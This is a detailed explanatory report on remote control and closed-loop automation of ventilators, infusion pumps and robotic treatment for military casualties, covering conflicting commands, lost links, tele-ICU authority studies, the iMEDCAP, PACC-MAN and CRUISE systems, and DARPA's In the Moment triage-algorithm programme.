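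The 2023 poster argued that a remote user would notice the degradation. That is plausible for a respiratory therapist in an office watching one patient's traces. But a physician monitoring four casualties might not notice that one patient's numbers had stopped changing, especially if the last ones received were good.

In the 2024 tests, the ventilator also received faulty commands of the kind a bad connection might produce. It handled commands arriving once a second and ignored attempts to adjust settings that do not exist. But when a command gave a real setting an impossible value, the ventilator substituted a different value. In an example from Zhang's slides, it received a request for a breath of 4,000 millilitres and set its maximum of 3,000, about six times a normal adult breath. A request for an invalid mode switched it to one labelled SPONT-APRV, which, judging by the label, seems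 to be for patients who are making some breathing effort themselves. Zhang wants further safety assessment of both responses. Keeping the old setting and sounding an alarm would be easier to defend, because somebody chose the old setting for this patient.

None of the published tests appears to have cut the link halfway through a change of settings. Losing the link during a single command would probably cause little trouble, since the command either arrives or doesn't. Most developers add remote control to an existing device, so a ventilator that loses its link would presumably keep running at the last setting it accepted, as it does when nobody touches it. A change of ventilation mode is more worrying because it involves several settings. If the physician selects the new mode and the link drops before the breath size and rate arrive, the patient could be left on a combination of settings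 that nobody chose.

The same team's usability test suggests a remedy. Fifteen respiratory therapists in Boston or Irvine, California, each operated a ventilator at the other site after watching a three-minute training video. They completed all 285 tasks without a hazardous error, though the network was undisturbed. Some asked to review and set every parameter of a new mode before switching to it. If the software sent all the new settings together, the ventilator could apply all of them or none, and after a dropout the medic and the physician would only need to check whether the change had gone through.

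### The Army's programme and its demonstrations

The US Army's Telemedicine and Advanced Technology Research Center (TATRC) paid for much of this work. MTEC's *Technology in Disaster Environments (TiDE) Multi-Topic* describes a network that TATRC funded during the pandemic so that distant critical-care staff could support improvised wards in places such as field hospitals and gymnasiums. By 2023 three teams had used the network in 34 hospitals across 14 states and territories, according to Goldman's slides. Many places that needed help had nobody who could run a ventilator if one arrived, so TATRC also funded ways for the distant staff to run it remotely.

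Goldman's laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital worked on the programme with Nihon Kohden and DocBox. The Army also chose Thornhill Medical, a Toronto manufacturer, and the software company Cognitive Medical Systems for an award of $853,668, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Their project would let a remote clinician operate an experimental two-channel drug pump and Thornhill's MOVES SLC, a portable unit that combines a ventilator, an oxygen concentrator and a vital-signs monitor.

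The partners first demonstrated the technology on 17 December 2021 and later held a second demonstration that included a simulated field hospital at Fort Detrick, Maryland. All the patients were simulated.

| Patient | Physician | Problem | What the physician changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Ana, California | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Stopped breathing after morphine; oxygen saturation fell to 82% | Switched the ventilator to a mode that delivers every breath |
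| Toronto, ready for transport | Seattle area | Low oxygen saturation | Raised the oxygen to maximum, without effect, then raised the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths; saturation rose |
| Cambridge | Cambridge | Low oxygen saturation | Raised the same pressure; blood pressure fell, so the physician increased a drug that raises it |
| Fort Detrick, in an evacuation pod for an unmanned aircraft | Tacoma, Washington | Low blood pressure, good oxygen level | Reduced the sedative and the ventilator pressure |

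Thornhill Medical's *Thriving at the leading edge of innovation* describes the clinicians in the Toronto scenario as "more than 2,500 miles away". Seattle and Toronto are about 2,060 miles apart in a straight line, so the company may have used the road distance. The figure hardly matters for the technology, because network quality affects control far more than distance does.

The demonstrations showed that the connections worked and that a physician could correct a side effect, as in the third scenario. They did not test disagreement, because nobody at the bedside objected to any of the changes. An objection could arise in a case like the last scenario. Reducing the sedative and the high ventilator pressure was sensible because both can lower blood pressure, but a casualty bleeding under a blanket can have the same readings. Emory Fry, the head of Cognitive Medical Systems, told 24x7 that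 remote operators may not share the local team's understanding of the patient, which makes it harder to make decisions and manage risk.

In another scenario at Fort Detrick, one medic looked after four casualties, two of them critically ill and on the same model of ventilator. Remote help is most valuable in such a scene, but the scene also worsens a risk Zhang lists, that of mismatching patient, device and control screen. A medic who adjusts the wrong ventilator might see the wrong chest move, while the physician in Tacoma would see a correct-looking response on the wrong patient's page.

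As of October 2023, the NKV-550 and DocBox system was a research demonstration that FDA had not cleared, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Remote control safety and performance testing* (2023). TATRC then tested a different system, its Remote Patient Management System, with soldiers and medics for about a month during a 2024 Army exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Field Experimentation is Crucial for Dependable Medical Devices, Researchers Say*. Afterwards the engineers worked on more reliable communications and on more autonomy for times when the network is slow or lost, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Army was therefore looking to software to take over some of the physician's work at those times.

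### When the medic and the physician both turn the dial

Suppose a soldier's pump is running at 300 millilitres a minute. The remote physician sees the soldier's blood pressure falling and orders 350. Two seconds later, the medic sees the soaked dressing and turns the pump down to 100 by hand. The physician's command arrives five seconds after that and sets the pump to 350, overriding the medic's more recent decision only because the command was delayed.

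Engineers call this contention for control. Zhang warns that it makes a device's behaviour unpredictable and confuses its operators, and the Army's partners gave it a separate session at the second demonstration. They have not published one rule for deciding whose command the device should follow, but their work contains several partial answers.

The NKV-550 has a lockout that lets each of its two screens enable or disable the other, so only one is active at a time. This works well across a doorway but could be dangerous over a satellite link, because the link might fail while the physician has control, leaving the medic with a locked panel. A lockout for field use would have to expire within seconds of losing contact or let the medic take back control at any time.

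*Towards Safe Medical Device Remote Control in Tele-Critical Care Applications* suggests, as an example, always ranking local control above remote control, so that the person at the bedside can take back control of the device or block all remote commands. It also calls for a clear indication of who is in control, which Zhang would put at every control point. This indication matters as much as the ranking, because a medic who doesn't know that a physician has changed the rate may attribute the effect to the patient's condition.

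Giving the medic priority over the remote physician is the better default in the field. The medic can see the patient, will still be there when the link fails and may be the only person able to deal with a line that has slipped out. Zhang notes that certain ventilation modes require a different breathing circuit, so some changes need the medic anyway. However, a tired or mistaken medic can cancel a correct adjustment from a far more expert physician. The device could reduce that risk by alerting the physician at once that the medic has taken over and by keeping the physician's proposed setting on the screen, where the medic can accept it later.

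Priority rules also have to account for when a command was sent. In the soldier's case, a simple ranking might not have blocked the late command, because the medic had already finished turning the dial when it arrived. The pump would need to reject any command the physician sent before seeing the medic's latest change. A device can do this by numbering its settings and requiring each command to include the number of the setting it is meant to replace.

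A rule that gives local controls priority determines which commands the machine follows, but it doesn't change the legal relationship between medic and physician. If a physician's order binds the paramedic, as under San Francisco's draft policy, a paramedic who uses local priority to undo it has disobeyed an order, much as if they had withheld a drug. If the physician is only an adviser, as on the military's teleconsultation line, remote control changes the arrangement, because the physician's advice now takes effect unless the medic intervenes.

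By 2023 an industry group, AAMI, was drafting a safety standard for remote control. Goldman's laboratory had also written a template for a safety case, a structured argument in which a manufacturer supports each claim about a device with evidence. One branch of the template deals with competing control. A manufacturer would therefore have to decide how its device handles conflicting commands, but two manufacturers could still choose opposite rules. A medic might then find that the ventilator gives priority to the nearest person while the pump follows the latest command. AFRL's *Interoperable Medical Platform for Autonomous Care Technologies* (2025) describes a platform the Air Force is developing to connect devices from several makers, with algorithms that suggest settings and an interface through which caregivers control the devices. Such a platform would be a natural place to enforce one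 rule across all the devices, covering the algorithm as well as the medic and the remote physician.

### Hospitals that let a distant doctor act

Hospitals have had remote physicians in intensive care for more than two decades. In tele-intensive care, or tele-ICU, specialists at a central hub watch patients in several units through monitors, records and video. The remote doctor usually writes an order, which the nurse or respiratory therapist at the bedside carries out, so a nurse who thinks the order is wrong can question it first. Direct control of a device removes that chance to object. The hospital evidence is therefore relevant to how much authority a distant doctor should have, but it is of little use in deciding whether that doctor should operate the device directly.

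Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring of intensive care patients with mortality*, recorded how much authority local doctors were willing to give a remote team. They compared 2,034 patients treated before the remote service began with 2,108 treated afterwards, in six intensive care units at five US hospitals. Local physicians gave the remote team full authority to treat 655 patients, or 31.1 per cent. For the rest, the team could step in only when life was in danger. Hospital deaths fell from 12.0 to 9.9 per cent, but after adjustment for severity of illness the difference could have been due to chance. The sickest patients seemed to benefit, while the less sick did no better or did worse.

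The study was a weak test of what a remote doctor can achieve, because the hub could not act on its own for two patients in three. Later researchers therefore compared levels of authority. *ICU Telemedicine Co-Management Methods and Length of Stay* (Hawkins, Lilly and colleagues, 2016) studied units served by one hub. In some, the remote doctors intervened directly and told the local team promptly afterwards. In others they watched and notified the local team, and a third group mixed the two methods. After adjustment for severity, hospital stays were about 18 per cent shorter with direct intervention than with notification alone. But the units were not randomly assigned to their methods, and a unit that welcomes outside intervention may differ in other ways, such as how well its staff work together.

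*Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies with 477,637 patients. Where remote doctors could make decisions, the risk of dying in intensive care was 18 per cent lower than with standard care alone. Where they only consulted, there was no advantage, and patients stayed in intensive care about a third of a day longer. The abstract also reports a shorter stay under remote authority, but its p-value of 0.14 does not match the confidence interval, which implies a value of about 0.025, so one of the two is probably a misprint. A bigger weakness is that each study compared a remote service with none, rather than comparing the two kinds of service directly. The two kinds ran in different hospitals, and differences between those hospitals may explain part of the gap.

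The largest direct comparison found the opposite pattern. Essay, Zhang and colleagues, in *Managed Critical Care*, drew on records from more than 200 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Bedside doctors had placed each patient in one of three categories:

- the remote team may act only in an emergency;
- it may also apply agreed best practices, such as standard preventive treatments;
- it may intervene fully without consulting the bedside doctor first.

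Patients in the two higher categories had 25 per cent higher odds of dying than those in the emergency-only category, after adjustment for age, severity score and several other factors. Essay and colleagues think that doctors hand more authority to the hub when a patient is getting worse, which an admission score cannot capture. This is likely, since doctors have most reason to want a second opinion on a deteriorating patient. The paper's conclusion that wider authority does no harm goes further than the data allow, because this tendency could also hide a real effect, whether harmful or beneficial.

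They also found that a consulting physician's odds of choosing one of the higher categories were 2.4 times those of the physician managing the patient. One reason they suggest is that consultants may hand over control to limit their own involvement or liability. The amount of remote authority may thus depend partly on who fills in the form.

Randomised trials have not settled the matter. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, a systematic review, found three trials that reported deaths in intensive care. Two found no evidence of a difference and one favoured care without telemedicine. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence very low. Every study compared telemedicine with standard care, so none randomised patients or units to different levels of remote authority.

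Hospitals seem to match authority to the local staff's expertise. *Implementation of coordinated spontaneous awakening and breathing trials* describes a hub in Utah and Idaho that co-manages patients in seven community hospital units but only offers consultation in eight units at larger referral centres. By that logic, a lone medic with little intensive-care training should accept a great deal of remote control. However, the hub's doctors have reliable video, the same records as the bedside team and a trained nurse always in the room, and a field unit lacks most of these.

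The three categories could still be useful in the field if someone chooses one before the link drops. In a hospital, the bedside doctor delegates authority to the remote one. A medic has no authority to run a ventilator and so cannot delegate it, which means the unit's medical officer would need to set the category in advance. The emergency-only category needs particular care because a remote physician may discover the emergency from data that are several minutes old.

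### Three evacuations for each medic

The Army is now comparing remote control directly with a machine that works alone. At a military research symposium in August 2026, Vliet and colleagues, most of them from Army research laboratories, presented a plan for a randomised crossover study. Each combat medic treats a simulated casualty in three 30-minute sessions in a cramped mock-up of an evacuation vehicle. In one session the medic works unaided, in another a remote clinician gives support and controls the devices, and in the third a closed-loop controller manages the fluid. The target in every session is a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg.

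Vliet and colleagues planned to recruit nine medics at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in the summer of 2026 and to publish a full report by the autumn. They do not appear to have published any results by early December. A rehearsal with one medic in February checked the procedures but produced no research data.

The study measures how many tasks the medics complete, how long they take, how quickly the casualty reaches the target pressure and how far the pressure strays from it. The medics also fill in questionnaires on workload and trust in the technology. Vliet and colleagues expect favourable opinions, faster care and less workload, based on earlier research with clinicians. They give no figures from that research, and no report of it seems to have been published, so the expectation is only a hypothesis for now.

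A crossover design suits a small study because each medic is compared with themselves, which removes differences in skill between medics. Nine medics is still very few. With a simple count, at least eight of the nine would have to do better with the controller to be reasonably sure that the result was not luck. If the controller really helps three medics in four hold the pressure closer to the target, that would happen only about 30 per cent of the time. A test that used the size of each medic's improvement would do somewhat better. A very large benefit would be clear, but a moderate one could easily be missed.

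Practice also complicates the comparison, because a medic's third evacuation will probably go better than the first, whatever the equipment. Nine medics cannot be divided equally among the six possible orders of three sessions, so some of the improvement from practice may be mistaken for an effect of the technology.

The pressure measures also favour the controller, since engineers built it to keep pressure near a set number. A medic who deliberately let the pressure sit at 90 because of a soaked dressing would score worse than the pump. The tasks the medic completes in the meantime are a fairer measure, because the main argument for either kind of help is that it frees the medic's hands for another casualty.

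With only nine medics, the study is too small to show that the system is safe. Even if a dangerous fault affected more than a quarter of medics who used the system, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of the nine encountered it. None of the listed measures records how often a medic overrides the remote clinician or the controller, or whether the override was right. The planned design also does not include a lost link. Cutting the connection without warning for five minutes in the remote-control session would show how long medics take to notice that nobody is managing the fluid and whether they can then take over the pump.

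## iMEDCAP and PACC-MAN: a system that waits for a distant physician and one that does not

In the summer of 2026 two teams presented systems for treating wounded soldiers before they reach a hospital. The European system, iMEDCAP, carries a casualty in a box with no medic aboard, and its robotic arm needs a remote physician's authorisation before taking an invasive step. The American system, PACC-MAN (Precision Automated Critical Care Management), adjusts fluids and drugs without a network, and a clinician at the bedside can override it with one tap on a screen. If the link failed, iMEDCAP might leave a dying casualty untreated, while PACC-MAN would continue treatment even if its pressure sensor was wrong.

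### iMEDCAP: a casualty with no medic aboard

The European Defence Fund gave iMEDCAP 25 million euros for three years from December 2023, according to TUM's *Robot treats injured people in flight* (2025), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, which leads the project. The 24 partners demonstrated the system in Estonia in June 2026, during NATO's medical exercise Vigorous Warrior. The German armed forces describe the steps in the Bundeswehr's *The future of tactical casualty evacuation*:

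1. A drone with a thermal camera finds the casualty, and a second drone uses radar to check for breathing, which it can detect through body armour.
2. Staff at a patient evacuation coordination centre decide whether to send an unmanned ground vehicle.
3. The vehicle drives itself to the casualty, who has already had first aid from a fellow soldier or given it to himself. People at the scene place him on a stretcher inside the patient box.
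4. The vehicle drives to a casualty collection point, and the box moves onto the Grille, an electric drone that can carry 175 kilograms for up to 50 kilometres.
5. The Grille flies to a medical facility.

Trained staff still fly the search drones remotely, and people still have to load and unload the casualty, so the helicopter magazine HeliOps overstates the system's autonomy when it calls this a fully autonomous chain.

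Inside the box, a monitor tracks the heart's electrical activity and the breathing rate. *Innovative MedEvac Decision, Coordination and Support System for Military Evacuation Scenarios* (Haid, Weber and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at a collection point can also fit an ear sensor that measures heart rate, oxygen saturation and core temperature. HeliOps adds a diagnostic camera, a 3D body scanner, a blood detector and an eye-movement sensor. The robotic arm can give a drug by autoinjector or relieve a tension pneumothorax (air trapped under pressure in the chest). A remote operator can also tighten a "smart" tourniquet.

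The project's descriptions differ on who must give permission, and for what. Haid and colleagues write that the arm acts only after medical staff at the coordination centre confirm, and that the person who authorises may be a "medic/doctor". The Bundeswehr requires a telemedicine specialist to initiate or confirm every *invasive* procedure, and HeliOps specifies a physician. A tourniquet can lead to the loss of a limb, but it does not break the skin. Haid and colleagues' rule requires confirmation for it, while the Bundeswehr's wording might not.

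Mission commanders and the staff who allocate vehicles have their own screens in the same coordination system. One person therefore authorises treatment and another chooses the vehicle, as with the soldier on the pump.

Nobody aboard can overrule the robotic arm. A conscious casualty is the only person aboard who could object to a needle, and he would have to do so over the audio and video link to the centre, which also carries the physician's permission.

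### How much of the work the physician does

For some treatments the remote physician does far more than approve. *Robotic end effector for decompression of tension pneumothorax* (Müller, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the robotic arm that pushes a needle and a thin plastic tube through the chest wall to let the trapped air out. The physician chooses an approximate spot with a 3D camera, uses ultrasound to find the gap between two ribs, and confirms the exact point. The robot then inserts the needle in about a second, waits five to ten seconds and withdraws it, leaving the tube in place. The physician watches the vital signs to judge whether the decompression worked.

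If the link fails before the physician confirms the insertion point, the robot has neither a target nor permission. If the link fails just afterwards, the robot should presumably finish, since stopping would leave a needle in the chest.

Müller and colleagues tested the needle mechanism on pork ribs, with a balloon underneath to imitate the trapped air. It succeeded in 10 of 11 valid attempts. They excluded another seven because the needle hit a rib, so it succeeded in 10 of 18 overall. They had lined up those attempts by touch and expect ultrasound guidance to avoid the ribs, but they have not yet tested the whole procedure under remote control. The box also limits where the needle can go in. Doctors now prefer a point on the side of the chest, where the needle fails in roughly 10 to 15 per cent of cases, but a casualty's arms cover it during transport. The team therefore chose the front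 of the chest, where studies have found failure rates of up to 38 per cent.

### No published rule for a lost link

iMEDCAP's developers have not published a rule for what the arm does if the link drops before a physician authorises treatment. Read literally, Haid and colleagues' account means that it does nothing. The project still seems to regard the question as open. Jänig (2026), in *Unmanned Autonomous Systems in the Context of Medical Evacuation During LSCO*, a set of slides from the hospital department that leads the project's medical work, lists among the remaining challenges the ethics of autonomous therapy "in case of LOC". The abbreviation can also mean loss of consciousness, but the question makes more sense if it means loss of communication.

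An earlier paper, *Ein neues Rettungskonzept für Schwerstverletzte in militärischen und zivilen Großschadenslagen* (Schmidbauer, Jänig and colleagues, 2023), sets out the concept behind the project. The concept requires unbroken telemedical care during transport, with an operator triggering treatments remotely. The paper also describes possible future closed-loop systems, such as a tourniquet that somebody puts loosely round the limb and that tightens by itself when a detector in the blanket senses blood. Schmidbauer and colleagues state that they had to keep the technical specifications secret, so a rule for what happens when the link is lost may exist without being public.

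Requiring an unbroken link does not settle what to do when the link breaks. The vehicle can find its way when jamming blocks satellite navigation, but the same attack might cut the medical link. The casualty would then travel on without a doctor. AMSUS's *Autonomous Patient Transport Unit (APTU)*, a conference abstract about the box, presents one carer's ability to watch several boxes at once as an advantage in a large war. But a fault at the coordination centre could leave all those casualties with no one to authorise treatment.

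A physician could reduce the problem by giving conditional permission before the vehicle leaves, such as "if contact is lost and the blood detector triggers, tighten the tourniquet on the left leg". This would be a standing order for one patient. The tourniquet is the easiest treatment to approve this way, because the trigger is simple and the physician can loosen it when contact returns. Using the needle is also better than waiting, since an untreated tension pneumothorax can kill within minutes. But a physician cannot usefully approve the needle in advance until the robot can find the right spot without help.

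### PACC-MAN: treatment within limits

PACC-MAN's developers assumed that the link would be missing. In *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)*, Johnson (2026) presented the system in August as a way to provide intensive care all the way from the place of injury to the field hospital. All the software runs on the equipment beside the patient. A solid-state sensor measures the pressure in an artery, and pumps deliver fluid, blood and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels).

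PACC-MAN is the core of a larger platform called ARCHER, which adds two algorithms. One controls the timing and rate of blood transfusion. The other inflates and deflates a balloon inside the aorta, the body's main artery, to slow bleeding below it without depriving the lower body of blood for too long. The three algorithms can run together or separately.

Since 2018 the software has no longer waited for a clinician to press a button. It acts within "clinical guardrails", and the clinician steps in only to object. Permission therefore comes from whoever sets the limits and whoever switches the system on. Johnson does not list the current limits, but Patel, Goenaga-Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation*, published the rules of an earlier version. It averages the mean arterial pressure over the past minute and responds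 as follows:

| Average pressure | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 70 mmHg | Look for a chance to reduce the vasopressor |
| 60 to 70 mmHg | Do nothing, unless the patient is on a lot of noradrenaline and the pressure in the large veins is low |
| 50 to 59 mmHg | Give a test dose of fluid, then favour fluid or vasopressor according to the result |
| Below 50 mmHg | Give fluid and increase the vasopressor at the same time |

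A test dose is 5 millilitres per kilogram over two minutes, or 350 millilitres for a 70-kilogram patient. If the pressure rises by at least 5 mmHg, the software classes the patient as responsive to fluid and gives more of it. Otherwise it relies more on the drug. A later version gives smaller doses, grades the response instead of splitting patients into two classes, and uses urine output and lactate, a substance that builds up in blood when tissues lack oxygen. Johnson reports that these changes cut the fluid given from 67.5 to 37.5 millilitres per kilogram, or from about 4.7 litres to 2.6 for a 70-kilogram patient.

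The screen shows the clinician coloured zones, the reason for each action, the last 30 minutes of readings and a time-stamped log. The override is one tap away from any view, but Johnson does not explain what it does. Stopping every pump could make blood pressure collapse as the noradrenaline wore off, while freezing every pump at its current rate would leave unwanted fluid running. The override would work better if it stopped the fluid and held the noradrenaline steady until the clinician chose a new rate.

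The arrangement also relies heavily on the medic's judgement. In Johnson's account, the clinician intervenes when the algorithm's logic "contradicts clinical intuition". Yet he gives combat medics' lack of intensive-care training as one reason for building the platform. A medic would often have good grounds for doubting a sensor, but much weaker grounds for doubting the algorithm's choice between noradrenaline and fluid.

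### What the animal experiments show

Patel and colleagues tested the software on anaesthetised pigs. They drew off 30 per cent of each pig's blood, blocked the aorta with a balloon for 30 minutes, then returned the blood and removed the balloon. Restoring flow after such a blockage makes the blood vessels slacken and blood pressure collapse. The software then ran the pigs' treatment for 255 minutes.

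The typical pig's pressure was between 60 and 70 mmHg for 77 per cent of that time and below 60 for 15 per cent. The pressure was too low about 46 per cent of the time in the first hour, but only about 1 per cent afterwards. Patel and colleagues think the early drop may be unavoidable with fluid and vasopressors alone. However, the first hour may matter most for a soldier.

These figures come from five of the eight pigs. The team excluded one after an error with the pump rates and another that died early after a fault in the injury procedure. They also excluded a third, which died suddenly of an unclear cause while the software was treating it, and this may make the software look better than it was. The experiment had no control group, and the pigs were no longer bleeding when treatment began. Patel and colleagues state that they did not test unstable blood-pressure signals, the kind of fault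 a medic would most need to catch.

*Precision Automated Critical Care Management* (Ganapathy, Patel and colleagues, 2023) again used pigs with this type of injury. Johnson now counts more than 200 large-animal studies, presumably treating each animal's experiment as one study, since he cites six papers. In one six-hour comparison, in animals with blood loss and the same kind of restored-flow injury, the fully automatic system did as well as surgeons at the bedside. Johnson's slides do not include the number of animals, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

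Johnson presents the result as evidence about cognitive load, but reaching the same blood pressure does not measure how hard a clinician had to work. He also reports a 50 per cent saving in blood, but he credits it to the aortic balloon and a rapid infuser together, so it cannot be attributed to the fluid algorithm. In animals with bleeding in the brain, the pressure strayed from its target one-seventh as much over 24 hours, though the comparison is not specified in the slides.

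The experiments support the claim that the software can manage an instrumented pig with known injuries. They provide no evidence about medics overriding the system, because the comparison was with surgeons and the automatic arm ran as a completely closed loop, with nobody correcting it. A medic with several casualties might miss a bad reading or wrongly stop good treatment, and the experiments did not test for either possibility.

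The developers also have money at stake. Johnson, Luke Neff and Timothy Williams co-founded Certus Critical Care, which Johnson names among the contributors to the platform. All three wrote the 2022 paper with Patel. A US military research programme paid for part of the work. No independent team has yet published a test of the override, though none of this makes the pig data wrong.

### Twenty minutes without a link

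An invented case shows how the two designs differ. A soldier weighing 70 kilograms has had a steady mean pressure of 65 mmHg. The reading drops to 55, and two minutes later the link fails for 20 minutes. In one version he is alone in iMEDCAP's box. In the other, a medic is with him and PACC-MAN runs the pumps by its published 2022 rules. The medic thinks the sensor is wrong because the soldier has a strong wrist pulse and answers questions sensibly.

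| Minute | iMEDCAP, nobody aboard | PACC-MAN, medic present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reading drops, and the system alerts the centre | The reading drops, and the change shows on the medic's screen |
| 1 | The physician checks the camera and other sensors, and asks the soldier how he feels | The pump starts a 350-millilitre test dose without asking anyone |
| 2 | The link fails before the physician authorises anything | The link fails and the pump keeps running. The medic taps the override after about 175 millilitres |
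| 2 to 4 | Nobody can authorise the arm | The medic measures the pressure with an arm cuff |
| 4 to 22 | The vehicle travels on. Under the published rule, the arm stays still | The medic treats by hand if the cuff reads 65, or hands control back to the pump if it reads 55 |
| 22 | The link returns, and the physician starts again from the current readings | The medic reports to the physician, using the 30-minute trend and the log |

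The cost of each course depends on whether the sensor was right:

| What happens | If the sensor is wrong | If the sensor is right |
|---|---|---|
| iMEDCAP waits | No harm | Up to 20 minutes without treatment |
| PACC-MAN runs on and nobody intervenes | About 700 millilitres of unneeded fluid, and perhaps an unneeded drug | Treatment starts after a minute |
| The medic pauses PACC-MAN and checks | About 175 millilitres of unneeded fluid | Treatment pauses for about two minutes |
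| The medic stops PACC-MAN and does not check | About 175 millilitres of unneeded fluid | Nearly 20 minutes without automatic treatment |

The figure of 700 millilitres is an estimate based on the pig experiment, in which the software made about 8.5 interventions an hour, or roughly three in 20 minutes. About three in five interventions were doses of fluid, so two doses of 350 millilitres are a fair guess. The newer version would probably give less.

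For PACC-MAN, the result also depends on how the sensor is wrong. If it reads 10 mmHg too low but still follows changes, treatment stops once the true pressure reaches about 70, a modest error. A sensor stuck at 55 is much more dangerous. The test dose produces no rise in the reading, so the software classes the soldier as unresponsive to fluid and increases the vasopressor. His true pressure climbs but the reading stays at 55, which can lead the software to increase the drug again. The published rules include steps to break a cycle of rising doses, but these steps give more fluid, which could restart the bleeding in a soldier with a fresh clot.

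With iMEDCAP, the harm from the outage depends on why the casualty's blood pressure is falling. If a limb is bleeding under a loose tourniquet, a 20-minute wait could kill him, and a single command would have prevented it. A tension pneumothorax could kill him well before the link returned. If he is bleeding inside the abdomen, the outage may change little, because the arm's needle and tourniquet can't reach the wound and the best treatment is to keep the vehicle moving. Giving fluid automatically might even hurt him. Schmidbauer and colleagues cite a 1994 trial in which patients with penetrating torso wounds did worse when they received intravenous fluid before surgery.

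The medic's best move is to pause the pump for two minutes and take a cuff reading. This does little harm whether or not the sensor is right, and it doesn't need a communications link. The override is valuable mainly because it gives the medic time for that check, so a medic who uses it to switch the machine off for good loses most of the benefit. PACC-MAN could encourage the check by asking for a cuff reading after each override and offering to resume if the reading agrees with the sensor.

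If the medic is away with another casualty during the outage, neither the medic nor a remote physician can intervene. The soldier then depends on limits set beforehand, such as a maximum amount of fluid per hour.

### CRUISE: a person decides, and the device fills in

The University of Pittsburgh's CRUISE (Cardiovascular Resuscitation Using Informed Semi-Closed Loop), which the university calls semi-autonomous, falls between the two. According to Poropatich, its software first checks whether the patient's circulation is failing, using a mean pressure below 65 or a heart rate above 110. It then estimates whether fluid would help, based on how much the amount of blood pumped per heartbeat varies with breathing. Finally, it estimates how tight the arteries are, which helps determine whether a vasopressor is worth giving.

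In the 20-minute case, a medic using CRUISE as an adviser would see a recommendation for fluid, doubt the reading and decline. No fluid would be given, and the lost link would not matter. With nobody beside the soldier, however, an adviser would do nothing, the same result as with iMEDCAP.

If a medic had to approve every intervention, PACC-MAN's rate of 8.5 an hour would mean an approval about every seven minutes for one casualty and about every two minutes for four. Johnson calls human reaction time the bottleneck of the older designs, and for a medic with four patients he is probably right. The medic could instead approve a short plan, such as up to two doses of fluid in the next 20 minutes, and make separate decisions only for larger steps like starting a vasopressor.

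CRUISE's pig experiments were less cautious than the university's description. The researchers cut the liver to cause internal bleeding, packed the wound and let the system treat the animals in a closed loop. It used sensors outside the body instead of the arterial catheter that ReFit had needed. All the animals recovered their circulation and reached the blood-pressure and heart-rate goals in an average of 46.5 minutes, compared with 52 minutes in the earlier work. Poropatich's slides do not give the number of animals, and a comparison with animals from a previous study is weaker than a randomised one.

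External sensors tend to fail when the patient is sickest, because there is little pulse left to measure. When the signal disappears, a backup algorithm in CRUISE therefore gives fluid and vasopressor until it returns. The backup started in every animal, on average 8.6 minutes after the injury, although the pressure signal was present for about 94 per cent of the treatment time. In these pigs a missing signal nearly always meant severe shock. In a vehicle on a rough road it may mean that a sensor has slipped off, and the backup could then give a stable soldier drugs he does not need. A medic can tell the difference by looking at the patient, so the backup would be safer if it asked the medic first and acted alone only when nobody answered within, say, 30 seconds.

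The Pittsburgh team planned to deliver a protocol in November 2026 for a usability study with an Air Force medical wing in San Antonio. The study could present real medics with the loose sensor and the patient in shock. The same university leads a consortium that wants to bring autonomous care into service. Its roadmap, which Poropatich, Gomez and colleagues describe in *The Medical Autonomous Care & Autonomous Movement (MACAM) Consortium*, begins with forward surgical units and field hospitals. That order is sensible because clinicians there can overrule a machine and have enough equipment to check it.

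Johnson's slides set a more ambitious goal that includes care on unmanned vehicles. If PACC-MAN were installed in a box like iMEDCAP's, nobody would be there to press its override button, and no physician could press it remotely during a communications outage. Its developers would need a second, independent sensor to replace the medic's hand on the patient's wrist, and would have to decide in advance what the pumps do when the two sensors disagree.

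## The In the Moment experiments: when medics would hand a triage decision to an algorithm

PACC-MAN and the other pumps work toward a target that a sensor can measure, such as blood pressure. Triage, deciding which casualties get help first, has no such target when two people are equally badly hurt. In 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a programme called In the Moment to find out when a medic would let an algorithm make such choices.

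### Decisions on which experts disagree

DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for research proposals, concerns decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted experts disagree. Developers usually test software against correct answers, so they needed another standard. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes one from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ's edge lies, so researchers check whether the software's line falls within the spread of lines that experts draw. In the Moment similarly checks whether an algorithm's priorities fall within the range of experts' priorities.

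*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, by the programme's manager, Turek (2024), also defines "trust" narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and separates it from technical measures such as the error rate. DARPA wanted algorithms that could decide "human-off-the-loop", without a person approving or supervising each decision, and it excluded approaches that needed one. Under such a system, a medic's last chance to influence the order of treatment may come before the first casualty arrives, when somebody sets the algorithm's priorities and switches it on.

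### Turning a medic's priorities into a setting

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, presented results from US military medical staff in 2026. They measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far a person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened;
- affiliation focus, or how far a person favours patients close to their own unit;
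- personal safety, or how much weight a person gives to their own safety under threat;
- search or stay, or how readily a person leaves current patients to look for others.

The experiment then ran as follows:

1. The medic answers triage questions that force a choice, and the answers produce a score on each attribute.
2. The researchers pick the algorithm setting closest to the medic's scores and the one furthest from them.
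3. The medic reads triage decisions from the matched algorithm, the mismatched one and a baseline algorithm that has no setting for these priorities.
4. The medic rates how far they trust each decision-maker.
5. The medic has to choose which of two decision-makers they would delegate to.

Kitware, a software company that built some of the algorithms, explains the setting in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple formula then selects the option closest to the target.

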